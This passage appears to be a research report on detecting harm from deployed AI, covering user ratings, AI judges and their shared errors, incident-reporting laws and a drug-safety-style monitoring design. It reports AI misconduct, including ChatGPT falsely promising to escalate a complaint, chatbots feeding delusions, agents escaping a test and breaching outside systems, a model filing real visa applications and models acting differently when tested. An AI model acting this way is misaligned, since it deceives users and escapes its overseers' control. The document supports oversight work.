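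| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Users tended to rate a conversation badly when they came to regret a message or a moral judgement.

The split partly reflects how the judge recognised harm. It often identified realised action distortion from the user's regret, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. It identified realised reality distortion from signs that the user now believed something false, and people are likely to be pleased when they have just been told they were right. A company relying on ratings would therefore learn about some of the messages users regretted, but would mistake many of the conversations that left users with false beliefs for successful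 ones.

A high rating for a conversation with harmful potential is harder to interpret. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult email may use every word and be better off for it. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Finally, users who choose to rate a conversation may differ from other users.

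The ratings also don't show what a model would learn in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to invite this behaviour. Choosing the highest-scored of up to 32 answers didn't make the behaviour much more or less common. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model still didn't reliably steer Claude away from the behaviour.

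In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have started confiding in it more. The researchers also suggest that better models could cause such a rise, because users would have fewer ordinary failures to rate.

Suppose 10,000 rated conversations include 4,000 about basic failures and 300 (3%) with harmful potential. If a better model prevents 3,000 of the failures and those users stop submitting ratings, the same 300 conversations make up 4.3% of the remaining 7,000. The rise also appeared within high-risk topics such as relationships, but Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes on those topics too, so this explanation could still hold.

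### Starting from unhappy users

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tried, in which AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. The judges then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

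In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. In their next message, the user told ChatGPT that all their data was gone. The judge could identify the problem from that message alone, while under passive reporting OpenAI would have learned of it only if the user had complained or given a thumbs-down.

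The judges also found known differences between models without being told what to look for. For example, they found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This is good evidence that they detect real differences, but it doesn't show how many unknown problems they miss.

The amount of harm such a search can reach depends on how many conversations turn sour. Let d be the share that do, and suppose they break the rules exactly twice as often as the others. Then:

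share of violations within reach = 2d / (1 + d)

Conversations that turn negative are twice as likely as others to contain a violation, so searching them first is an efficient use of a judge's time. But they contain only 9.5% of the violations if 5% of conversations turn negative, and a third if 20% do, so even a perfect judge would miss most violations if it read nothing else.

Harm that pleases the user is the hardest for this method to find. If Claude persuades a man that he is a prophet, the man may sound happier with every message. The method could still catch some delusions, because a person who believes her neighbours are stalking her may sound more and more frightened. Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that it would also catch some of the regretted messages.

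Harm to other people can also go undetected. One user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the pleas became more desperate and it classified them as a sign of the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The judge would probably have missed the scam if the messages had been cheerful.

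### Do better judges mean better oversight?

Sheahan also tested whether more capable models make better judges, using conversations that human experts had labelled. The test used two standard measures. Recall is the share of real problems that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real problems. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

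F1 scores rose with each newer judge, from o1 to o3 to GPT-5, mostly because recall improved. The newer judges' severity estimates were also closer to the experts'. OpenAI had released o1 only about a year earlier, and Sheahan concludes that it was not capable enough for this work.

This is the best evidence that oversight can improve as AI does. Users may get worse at spotting faults as the faults become rarer and better hidden. But a company can replace its judge with a stronger one every few months and have the new judge reread any old conversations it has kept. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study the trend.

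But every judge in Sheahan's test read answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the results show that a stronger judge finds more problems in the same conversations. In real use, the models being judged also improve, and their remaining faults may be harder to find. A fairer test would pair each judge with models of its own generation and measure whether the share of faults it catches rises or falls.

Expert labels also limit what the test can show. Suppose a set of conversations contains 100 real faults and the experts recognise 80 of them. A judge that flags exactly those 80 gets a perfect F1 score of 1. A better judge that finds all 100 gets only 0.89, because the extra 20 count as false alarms. So a judge that became better than the experts at finding subtle faults would get a lower score for it.

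Experts don't always agree, either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, and agreed 71–77% of the time. A developer could give experts more evidence, such as what later happened to the user, but rarely has any.

### Why most alarms about a rare harm can be false

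Suppose a judge catches 90% of conversations with severe reality distortion potential (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). If the true rate is 0.076%, this is what it would do with a million conversations:

| | Severe potential | No severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 9,992 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 989,248 |

Its precision would be:

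684 / (684 + 9,992) = 6.4%

Even if the judge classifies 99% of conversations correctly, about 94% of its alarms would be false, because harmless conversations are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the severe ones. For half its alarms to be correct, the judge would need to correctly classify about 99.93% of harmless conversations.

OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, less than 1% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

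A test set with many problem cases hides this weakness. If 30% of test conversations were severe, this judge would have a precision of 97% and an F1 score of 0.94, but in ordinary use its F1 score would be 0.12. Sheahan's test set also contained a larger share of problem cases than real traffic does, so its scores cannot show how many alarms would be false in practice.

Anthropic's pipeline must have had a false-positive rate far below 6.4%, because it flagged only 760 conversations per million as severe for reality distortion. Still, if it wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,500, about half of those 760 would be false positives. A check of 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that low. Reading 200 randomly chosen conversations flagged as severe would give a useful estimate of the pipeline's precision, if users agreed to let someone read them.

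### When two judges make the same mistake

A company could require a second judge to agree before it raises an alarm. This works extremely well if the judges make their mistakes independently, but they often make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

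Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. Using that figure for two judges with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives these results per million conversations:

| | Severe cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
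|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 684 | 9,992 | 6% |
| Two judges, unrelated errors | 616 | 100 | 86% |
| Two judges, correlation of 0.21 | 630 | 2,177 | 22% |

The correlation between judges could be higher or lower for false alarms about delusions, but even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of adding judges. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.21, no number of judges can provide more information than about five independent ones (1 / 0.21).

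When two models both accept a false claim, nobody investigates it, which makes this error worse than both rejecting a true one. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models assess the same true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

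The same researchers found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. The method cannot detect when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

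*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

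*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. A company that uses its best model to check its cheaper ones runs this risk. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Opus judged conversations that came mostly from Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. Switching to a specialised grading model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that such models made many of the same mistakes as general language models, and that more expensive versions did too.

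Most of this research used questions with a definite answer or tasks with grading criteria. Spotting flattery in a finished conversation may be easier than resisting an insistent user during one, so a judge could recognise faults that it would have committed itself. Opus flagged more than a thousand conversations with other Claude models as severe, but nobody knows how many it missed.

### Who reads the alarms?

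OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a combination of automated detection, user reports and human review. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "a small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

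A much larger team would struggle too. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, reviewing 76,000 severe cases at five minutes each would take about 800 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 6% of the judge's alarms were correct, there would be more than a million alarms a day, and reviewing them would take about 11,000 people. The company could raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would miss more cases. It could also let another model decide which alarms a person sees, but the two models might make the same mistakes.

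Checking for missed cases takes even longer. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is severe, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 at random to have a 95% chance of coming across one. That would take 2,500 hours, and people often overlook targets this rare. Sampling mostly from conversations about relationships and health would be quicker but less likely to reveal a harm that nobody expected.

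Automated flags also help only if someone acts on them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem, though it doesn't show that anyone there saw a flag at the time.

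When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. Adler describes Brooks as sceptical, but a more trusting user would have thought the report had gone through and would not have sent another. A judge searching for that promise could find such users easily, because the promise and the attempted complaint are both in the text.

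### Will the records stay readable?

A judge can only read what the system writes down. Many current models reason in readable text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they also store their memories as text. These records help a judge see why a model did something, as well as what it did.

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) identify more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. For example, future models might reason in internal states that people cannot read, or store memories as numbers instead of text. AISI says that current methods largely work well for today's systems, and that experts disagree about whether hidden reasoning will replace readable reasoning.

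If readable reasoning disappeared, judges would have to rely on what a system does. Taylor and colleagues consider this adequate only as a minimum, for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Deleting a company's backups might be obvious in this way, but copying prices from the wrong table would not be, because it looks the same as copying them from the right one.

Some models can already tell when they are being tested and behave differently. This makes pre-release tests less reliable and records of ordinary use more valuable. Tools that examine a model's internal workings could eventually make up for some of this lost reliability, but Taylor and colleagues judge that the more advanced tools are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

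These warnings are mostly expert judgements about the future. When the institute calls a form of degradation "likely", it means the degradation has a 55–75% chance of happening before AI fully takes over AI research. These forecasts are a good reason to start measuring how much judges can still see, but they aren't evidence that judges can already see less.

### Harm that never reaches the log

Even a perfect judge reading a complete transcript would miss harm that happens outside the conversation, such as regret a year later. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see a user growing more dependent over fifty chats that each looked ordinary. Linking each user's conversations would help, but it would give users less privacy.

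Harm to the people users describe, such as a brother whom Claude wrongly calls a narcissist, is also usually missing from the records. Some conversations can't be searched. OpenAI's judges read conversations only from users whose settings allow it, which may leave out people who are particularly careful about what they share.

A judge can sometimes recognise danger without knowing the outcome. If ChatGPT told the man with bromide poisoning that he could replace table salt with sodium bromide, a judge with some knowledge of chemistry could have flagged the answer that day, even though he was content with it. A search for unhappy users would probably have missed him. If ChatGPT only listed bromide as a substitute for chloride, as it did when his doctors asked, the judge would have had to guess that he meant to eat it. The blood test that proved he had eaten it was in the hospital's records.

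## What do AI incident-reporting rules and public databases pick up?

The man with bromide poisoning never complained about ChatGPT, and the public knows about his case only because his doctors wrote it up. Other public records of AI harm also depend on somebody noticing it:

| Who has to notice | Where the harm gets recorded |
|---|---|
| Users and other people affected | Complaints, posts on social media |
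| Journalists | News stories, which incident databases collect |
| Companies | Reports required by law, filings for investors |
| Officials | Investigations, government tests, court cases |

Companies' own monitoring detects few of the AI incidents that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had identified the rest. The share of all failures that companies catch could be higher, because those they find and quietly fix are rarely reported publicly.

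Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed signs of the monitoring that EU law requires, compared with 5.3% of the others. That comparison is nearly circular, because they scored the monitoring partly by how each incident was detected.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and draws mostly on news stories. It includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the world's news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts the AI Incident Database at over 1,600 reports and the OECD monitor at over 17,000 incidents.

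Much of that gap comes from how the two collect and define incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD's records for actual harm involving AI and merged duplicates. That left 6,129 incidents since 2016 that they had not already found in two hand-curated databases.

Neither total accounts for how much AI is used, so neither gives a rate of harm. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate would have fallen by a third, assuming journalists still covered the same share of incidents. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* also warns that totals for past years change. For example, in September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a Kansas case that a local news station had covered in October 2022.

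Another recent entry concerns an Australian patient whose doctor used AI to write up an appointment. The software falsely recorded that the patient took illegal drugs. The entry shows that this can happen, but not how many other patients have false drug histories in notes they have never read.

News coverage also favours certain kinds of harm. A deepfake scam makes a much better news story than a spreadsheet with out-of-date prices, because it has a victim and a culprit. In Allmendinger and colleagues' combined set of 9,001 incidents, 43% involved malicious actors or misuse, and only 13% involved failures and limitations of the AI system itself.

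### What companies must report, and how fast

Some laws now require companies to report incidents themselves. The American ones cover frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe most of these rules, and Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) adds New York's 24-hour deadline:

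| Law | Who must report | What | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
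| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois starts at about the same time. The EU's rule for general-purpose models already applies. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems does not appear to have started, since *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), published in October, describes its data as a baseline from before mandatory EU reporting.

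California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York has adopted the same definition:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

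Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers more everyday harm. It includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident counts even if the AI system caused it indirectly.

The bromide case would probably not qualify in California, because one man following bad advice is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. It might qualify under the EU's definition, but only if OpenAI learned of it and accepted that ChatGPT had contributed.

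A reporting deadline doesn't help with an incident that the company never discovers. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also require post-market monitoring, in which the provider keeps collecting data on how the system performs. This comes closest to active surveillance, but it would not usually cover a general chatbot's advice on a failing marriage.

### A breach below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach could not qualify as a loss of control under California's definition.

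OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. The office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

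OpenAI published a report on the breach and allowed an outside investigation, so the public learned a good deal about it anyway. Companies have handled other breaches less openly. When an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month after discovering it, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

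A reporting threshold based mainly on injury will exclude many of the warnings that come before an injury. The argument for a high threshold is that if companies had to report every odd action by every agent, officials could spend their time on trivial events and miss an important one. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

### The federal process begun in October 2026

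In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

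The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or penalise companies.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about AI policy (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. As of the end of November, no federal law clearly required companies to report an agent's escape.

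The US government has at least defined what it wants to hear about. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US standards agency wrote with two security agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices concerning "control incidents". In these incidents, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, as Hoefer explains. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would very likely count. The document also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

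Even under this wider definition, the company still has to find the incident itself. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI, a research organisation, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. The public learned of recent incidents through independent research, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and disclosures by AI firms.

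It makes seven proposals. Two would widen what companies must report to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Three would improve investigations, through independent inquiries into serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Another would test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. The last would require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up checks and lessons shared across the industry.

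The first two proposals would have brought the Hugging Face breach within the rules. Better attribution could help with harms that companies overlook, since a breached business that can identify the agent's developer can complain to that developer. The other proposals mostly improve what happens after somebody has found the problem.

A candid incident report describes what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. A safe harbour from liability would probably make companies' reports franker, but it could leave the people harmed with less redress.

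Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what goes wrong. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models. It also argues that New York's focus on the resources used to train a model is a poor way to identify risky agents.

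### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether this brings AI incidents to light. They matched incidents from the AI Incident Database to US-listed companies, which gave them 307 incidents at 21 companies, and searched each company's filings for the next 12 months:

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
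|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A legal consequence, without identifying the incident | 3 |
| General language about AI risks | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language covered both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few substantive disclosures mostly involved formal legal action or large sums, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents, but seven disclosures in total are too few to show whether severity makes a difference.

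Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of 1,901 incidents. Companies themselves reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A company whose car injures someone can expect a lawsuit, but it probably won't be sued for leaving the public slightly worse informed.

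Securities filings therefore picked up between 1% and 2% of the incidents that had already made the news. The companies may not have broken any rules, since most incidents are too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. The figures leave out unlisted firms, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Reports about AI medical devices

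Medical devices have had stronger reporting rules for decades. Manufacturers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also report some near misses, specifically malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A machine for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper says that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. This conflicts with its table, in which the four most-reported product types account for only 82%.

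The reports are heavily concentrated in a few products. Babic and colleagues had no data on how often people used each device, so the concentration doesn't show that those products are the most dangerous. They suggest that the manufacturers may just be unusually diligent about reporting.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Two reports described deaths, but in both cases the person reporting said the device was not to blame.

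A larger problem is that the FDA's categories of death, injury and malfunction don't fit some typical AI faults. Suppose a program for reading scans worked well in the hospitals where its developer tested it, but misses more tumours in a hospital with different patients. The program runs normally and each missed tumour looks like a mistake a doctor might make, so nobody notices a malfunction to report.

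*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the devices it studied had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower than for devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their faults may be harder to recognise. More devices were recalled than had adverse event reports, so companies must have recalled some without a report.

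### Pooling reports about one system

Instead of waiting for journalists or companies, a developer or regulator could ask the people affected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends public reporting alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting by companies. Dai and colleagues have worked out a version they call aggregated individual reporting, which has three parts:

1. People affected by one particular system report experiences that seem wrong to them.
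2. An administrator pools the reports over time to learn how that system behaves. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.
3. If the reports show a pattern that the administrator has defined as a problem, it takes an action linked to that pattern, such as withdrawing an update.

Existing incident databases mix news events about many systems and cannot describe any one system in detail.

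Pooling reports can reveal harm that no single person could recognise. A loan applicant can't tell from one rejection letter whether the bank's algorithm discriminates. But if a non-profit collected reports from many applicants and found that financially healthy Black applicants were refused more often, it could gather evidence for a legal case. Applicants could report on suspicion alone, without meeting the higher standard of evidence that stops many doctors from reporting drug reactions.

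Dai and colleagues mainly argue that people find failures nobody thought to test for. Users know their jobs and cultures, and try things that a developer's test team would not. During the GPT-4o episode, some users noticed worse answers to quantitative questions, while others invented odd prompts to see how far the flattery would go. An AI judge can also search for unexpected patterns, but a report adds the user's view that something was wrong.

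There is still little evidence that such a system would work for AI, because Dai and colleagues know of none in mainstream use. They also concede that social media, the nearest existing substitute, mostly reveals faults that spread easily, and that an influential study of users' online audits drew on cases that were already famous. With a dedicated reporting form, complaints wouldn't need to go viral, but people would still have to suspect a problem, so the form should work best where they can check the AI's output. For example, a doctor can correct an AI's notes on an appointment they attended, but someone asking about an unfamiliar illness has much less to check the answer against.

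### What people post on Reddit

Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged about 575,000 as describing AI harms. They then had the model build a classification from the posts, without starting from an expert list, which produced 12 broad categories with 47 subdivisions.

Some of the results would be hard to find in an incident database or a company's error logs. People described grief when a company discontinued their AI companion, and trouble at work when employers adopted AI too early. Posts about agents breaching people's privacy and security became more common. These are good leads, and the method can produce them much faster than an expert committee can.

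The posts are much weaker evidence of how common a harm is. Some express fear about AI instead of describing something that happened, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Researchers checked the filter on 50 flagged posts and 50 unflagged ones, and reported a precision of 70% and a recall of 97%. At that precision, about 170,000 flagged posts did not describe an AI harm, although a later step was meant to remove many of them.

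The recall figure is misleading because half the posts in the check were flagged, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. The results imply that one of the 50 unflagged posts described a harm. If the same share of all unflagged posts described harms, the filter missed about 100,000 such posts and its true recall was closer to 80%. That estimate is based on a single post, so it could be far off in either direction.

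## How should AI deployment monitoring use the lessons of drug safety?

Reddit posts and drug-safety reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but they can't show how common those harms are. Drug regulators therefore follow up some reports with studies that count how many people took the drug and include a comparison group. AI companies could often do the same faster and more cheaply, because they already hold records of use and can give two versions of a product to similar users at the same time. But unlike a drug maker, an AI company can also train its product on the complaints about it.

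### How far the comparison holds

Under-reporting, a known problem in drug safety, can easily affect AI monitoring too, since most chatbot users have less training than doctors and less reason to report harm. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) warns that relying on clinicians to report harm from language-model tools risks under-reporting and late signals, as it does for medicines.

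AI, like drugs, can also cause harms that resemble ordinary misfortune. If a chatbot's advice raised the share of couples who separate in a year from 2% to 3%, no couple could tell whether the advice had caused their separation. Publicity is also likely to distort complaints about AI, as it distorted reports about dabigatran. After a week of news stories about chatbots and delusions, a company should expect more complaints about delusions even if its product hasn't changed.

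AI companies have a big advantage in denominators, because a chatbot company can count its conversations and record which model answered each one. The total isn't always the right denominator, though. For the bromide case, the right one would be the number of people who asked what could replace salt or chloride, which the company would have to search its conversations to find. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers may have no count at all.

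In other ways, AI is harder to monitor. A rofecoxib tablet was the same product in 2004 as in 1999. Cursor, however, releases a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours, so complaints from a single week could concern more than 30 versions. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the methods used for medical devices need to be adapted for models that change continuously and behave differently in each dialogue.

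Doctors have criteria for diagnosing a heart attack, but nobody has an agreed definition of harmful flattery. The effects of flattery also usually occur outside the conversation, so chat logs don't record them. A chatbot trained on thumbs-down ratings can learn to make mistakes that users don't notice, whereas reports about dabigatran could not change the drug to make bleeding harder for patients to notice.

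### A monitoring design

Each part of this design answers a failure that drug regulators or AI companies have already run into:

| Part of the design | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Version records | Nobody can tell which version caused a harm |
| Random samples, read regardless of complaints | Users don't notice or report most harms |
| Staged releases with a concurrent comparison group | Publicity or a change in users looks like a change in the product |
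| Follow-up surveys | The harm happens after the conversation ends |
| Harmless planted faults | Silence could mean good answers or inattentive users |
| Preset thresholds for action | Staff explain away a warning |
| Some signals kept out of training | The model learns to satisfy the measure |
| Independent access to data | The company decides what to look for and what to publish |

Version records should include everything that shaped an AI system's answer, such as the model, its standing instructions, its tools and any stored memories. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) recommends recording the version and the surrounding software in every report of harm from medical AI. It also proposes that investigators reproduce the error, then change or remove one component at a time to find the cause, much as doctors stop and restart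 a drug to see whether a reaction returns.

Repeating an exposure to find out what caused a harm is much easier with software than with patients. An investigator can send the same question 200 times to each of two versions of an AI system without endangering anyone. If the old version gives a dangerous answer twice and the new one does so 14 times, the update probably caused the increase. However, rerunning the question shows only what caused the dangerous answers, not whether one of them made a user ill.

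Pinterest already uses random samples to estimate, every day, what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Software gives each item a risk score, and riskier items have a higher chance of selection. The analysts correct for this, so an item with five times the usual chance of selection counts one fifth as much. Low-risk items can still be selected, because otherwise the sample would miss every harm that the risk score misses.

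Pinterest's prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, good evidence that complaints and prevalence measure different things. Pinterest's task is easier than a chatbot company's in one respect, because a reviewer can usually tell by looking at a picture that it breaks a rule, but can't tell by reading a chatbot's answer that a price in it came from the wrong table.

**Staged releases** let a company give a new version to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. Both groups see the same news in the same week, and chance decides who gets which version, so neither publicity nor confounding should explain a large difference between the groups. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work for Google, recommend staged rollouts for health products, along with silent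 trials in which the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. They consider complaints and reports of serious events unlikely to be enough on their own.

The comparison has to count faults that reviewers find. OpenAI had a concurrent comparison group for its GPT-4o update, but it compared the groups on users' ratings and behaviour, and users liked the updated model's flattery.

Detecting a small increase in harm also requires a large sample. With 20,000 conversations from each version, a doubling from 40 harms to 80 would stand out, but a rise from 40 to 50 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase like this, reviewers would have to read about 140,000 conversations from each version. A short trial will also miss harms that build up over months, so the company would need to keep some users on the old version for longer, which is hard to justify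 if the new one seems safer.

Follow-up surveys can find some of those slower harms. A company could ask a random sample of users, a month after they sought advice about money or a relationship, what they did and how it turned out. People with bad outcomes may be less willing to answer. If they are half as likely to respond as other users, and 2% of respondents report a bad outcome, the true rate is about 4%. A survey also needs a comparison group, such as users randomly assigned a different version of the system.

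Alert thresholds should be set in advance because people are good at explaining away bad news. Rofecoxib stayed on sale after a trial found a fivefold difference in heart attacks, and OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' unease. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) recommends writing the monitoring plan before deployment, including the baseline, the alert thresholds, the people responsible and the rollback criteria. The thresholds also have to allow for repeated checking, as the sequential tests used for vaccines do.

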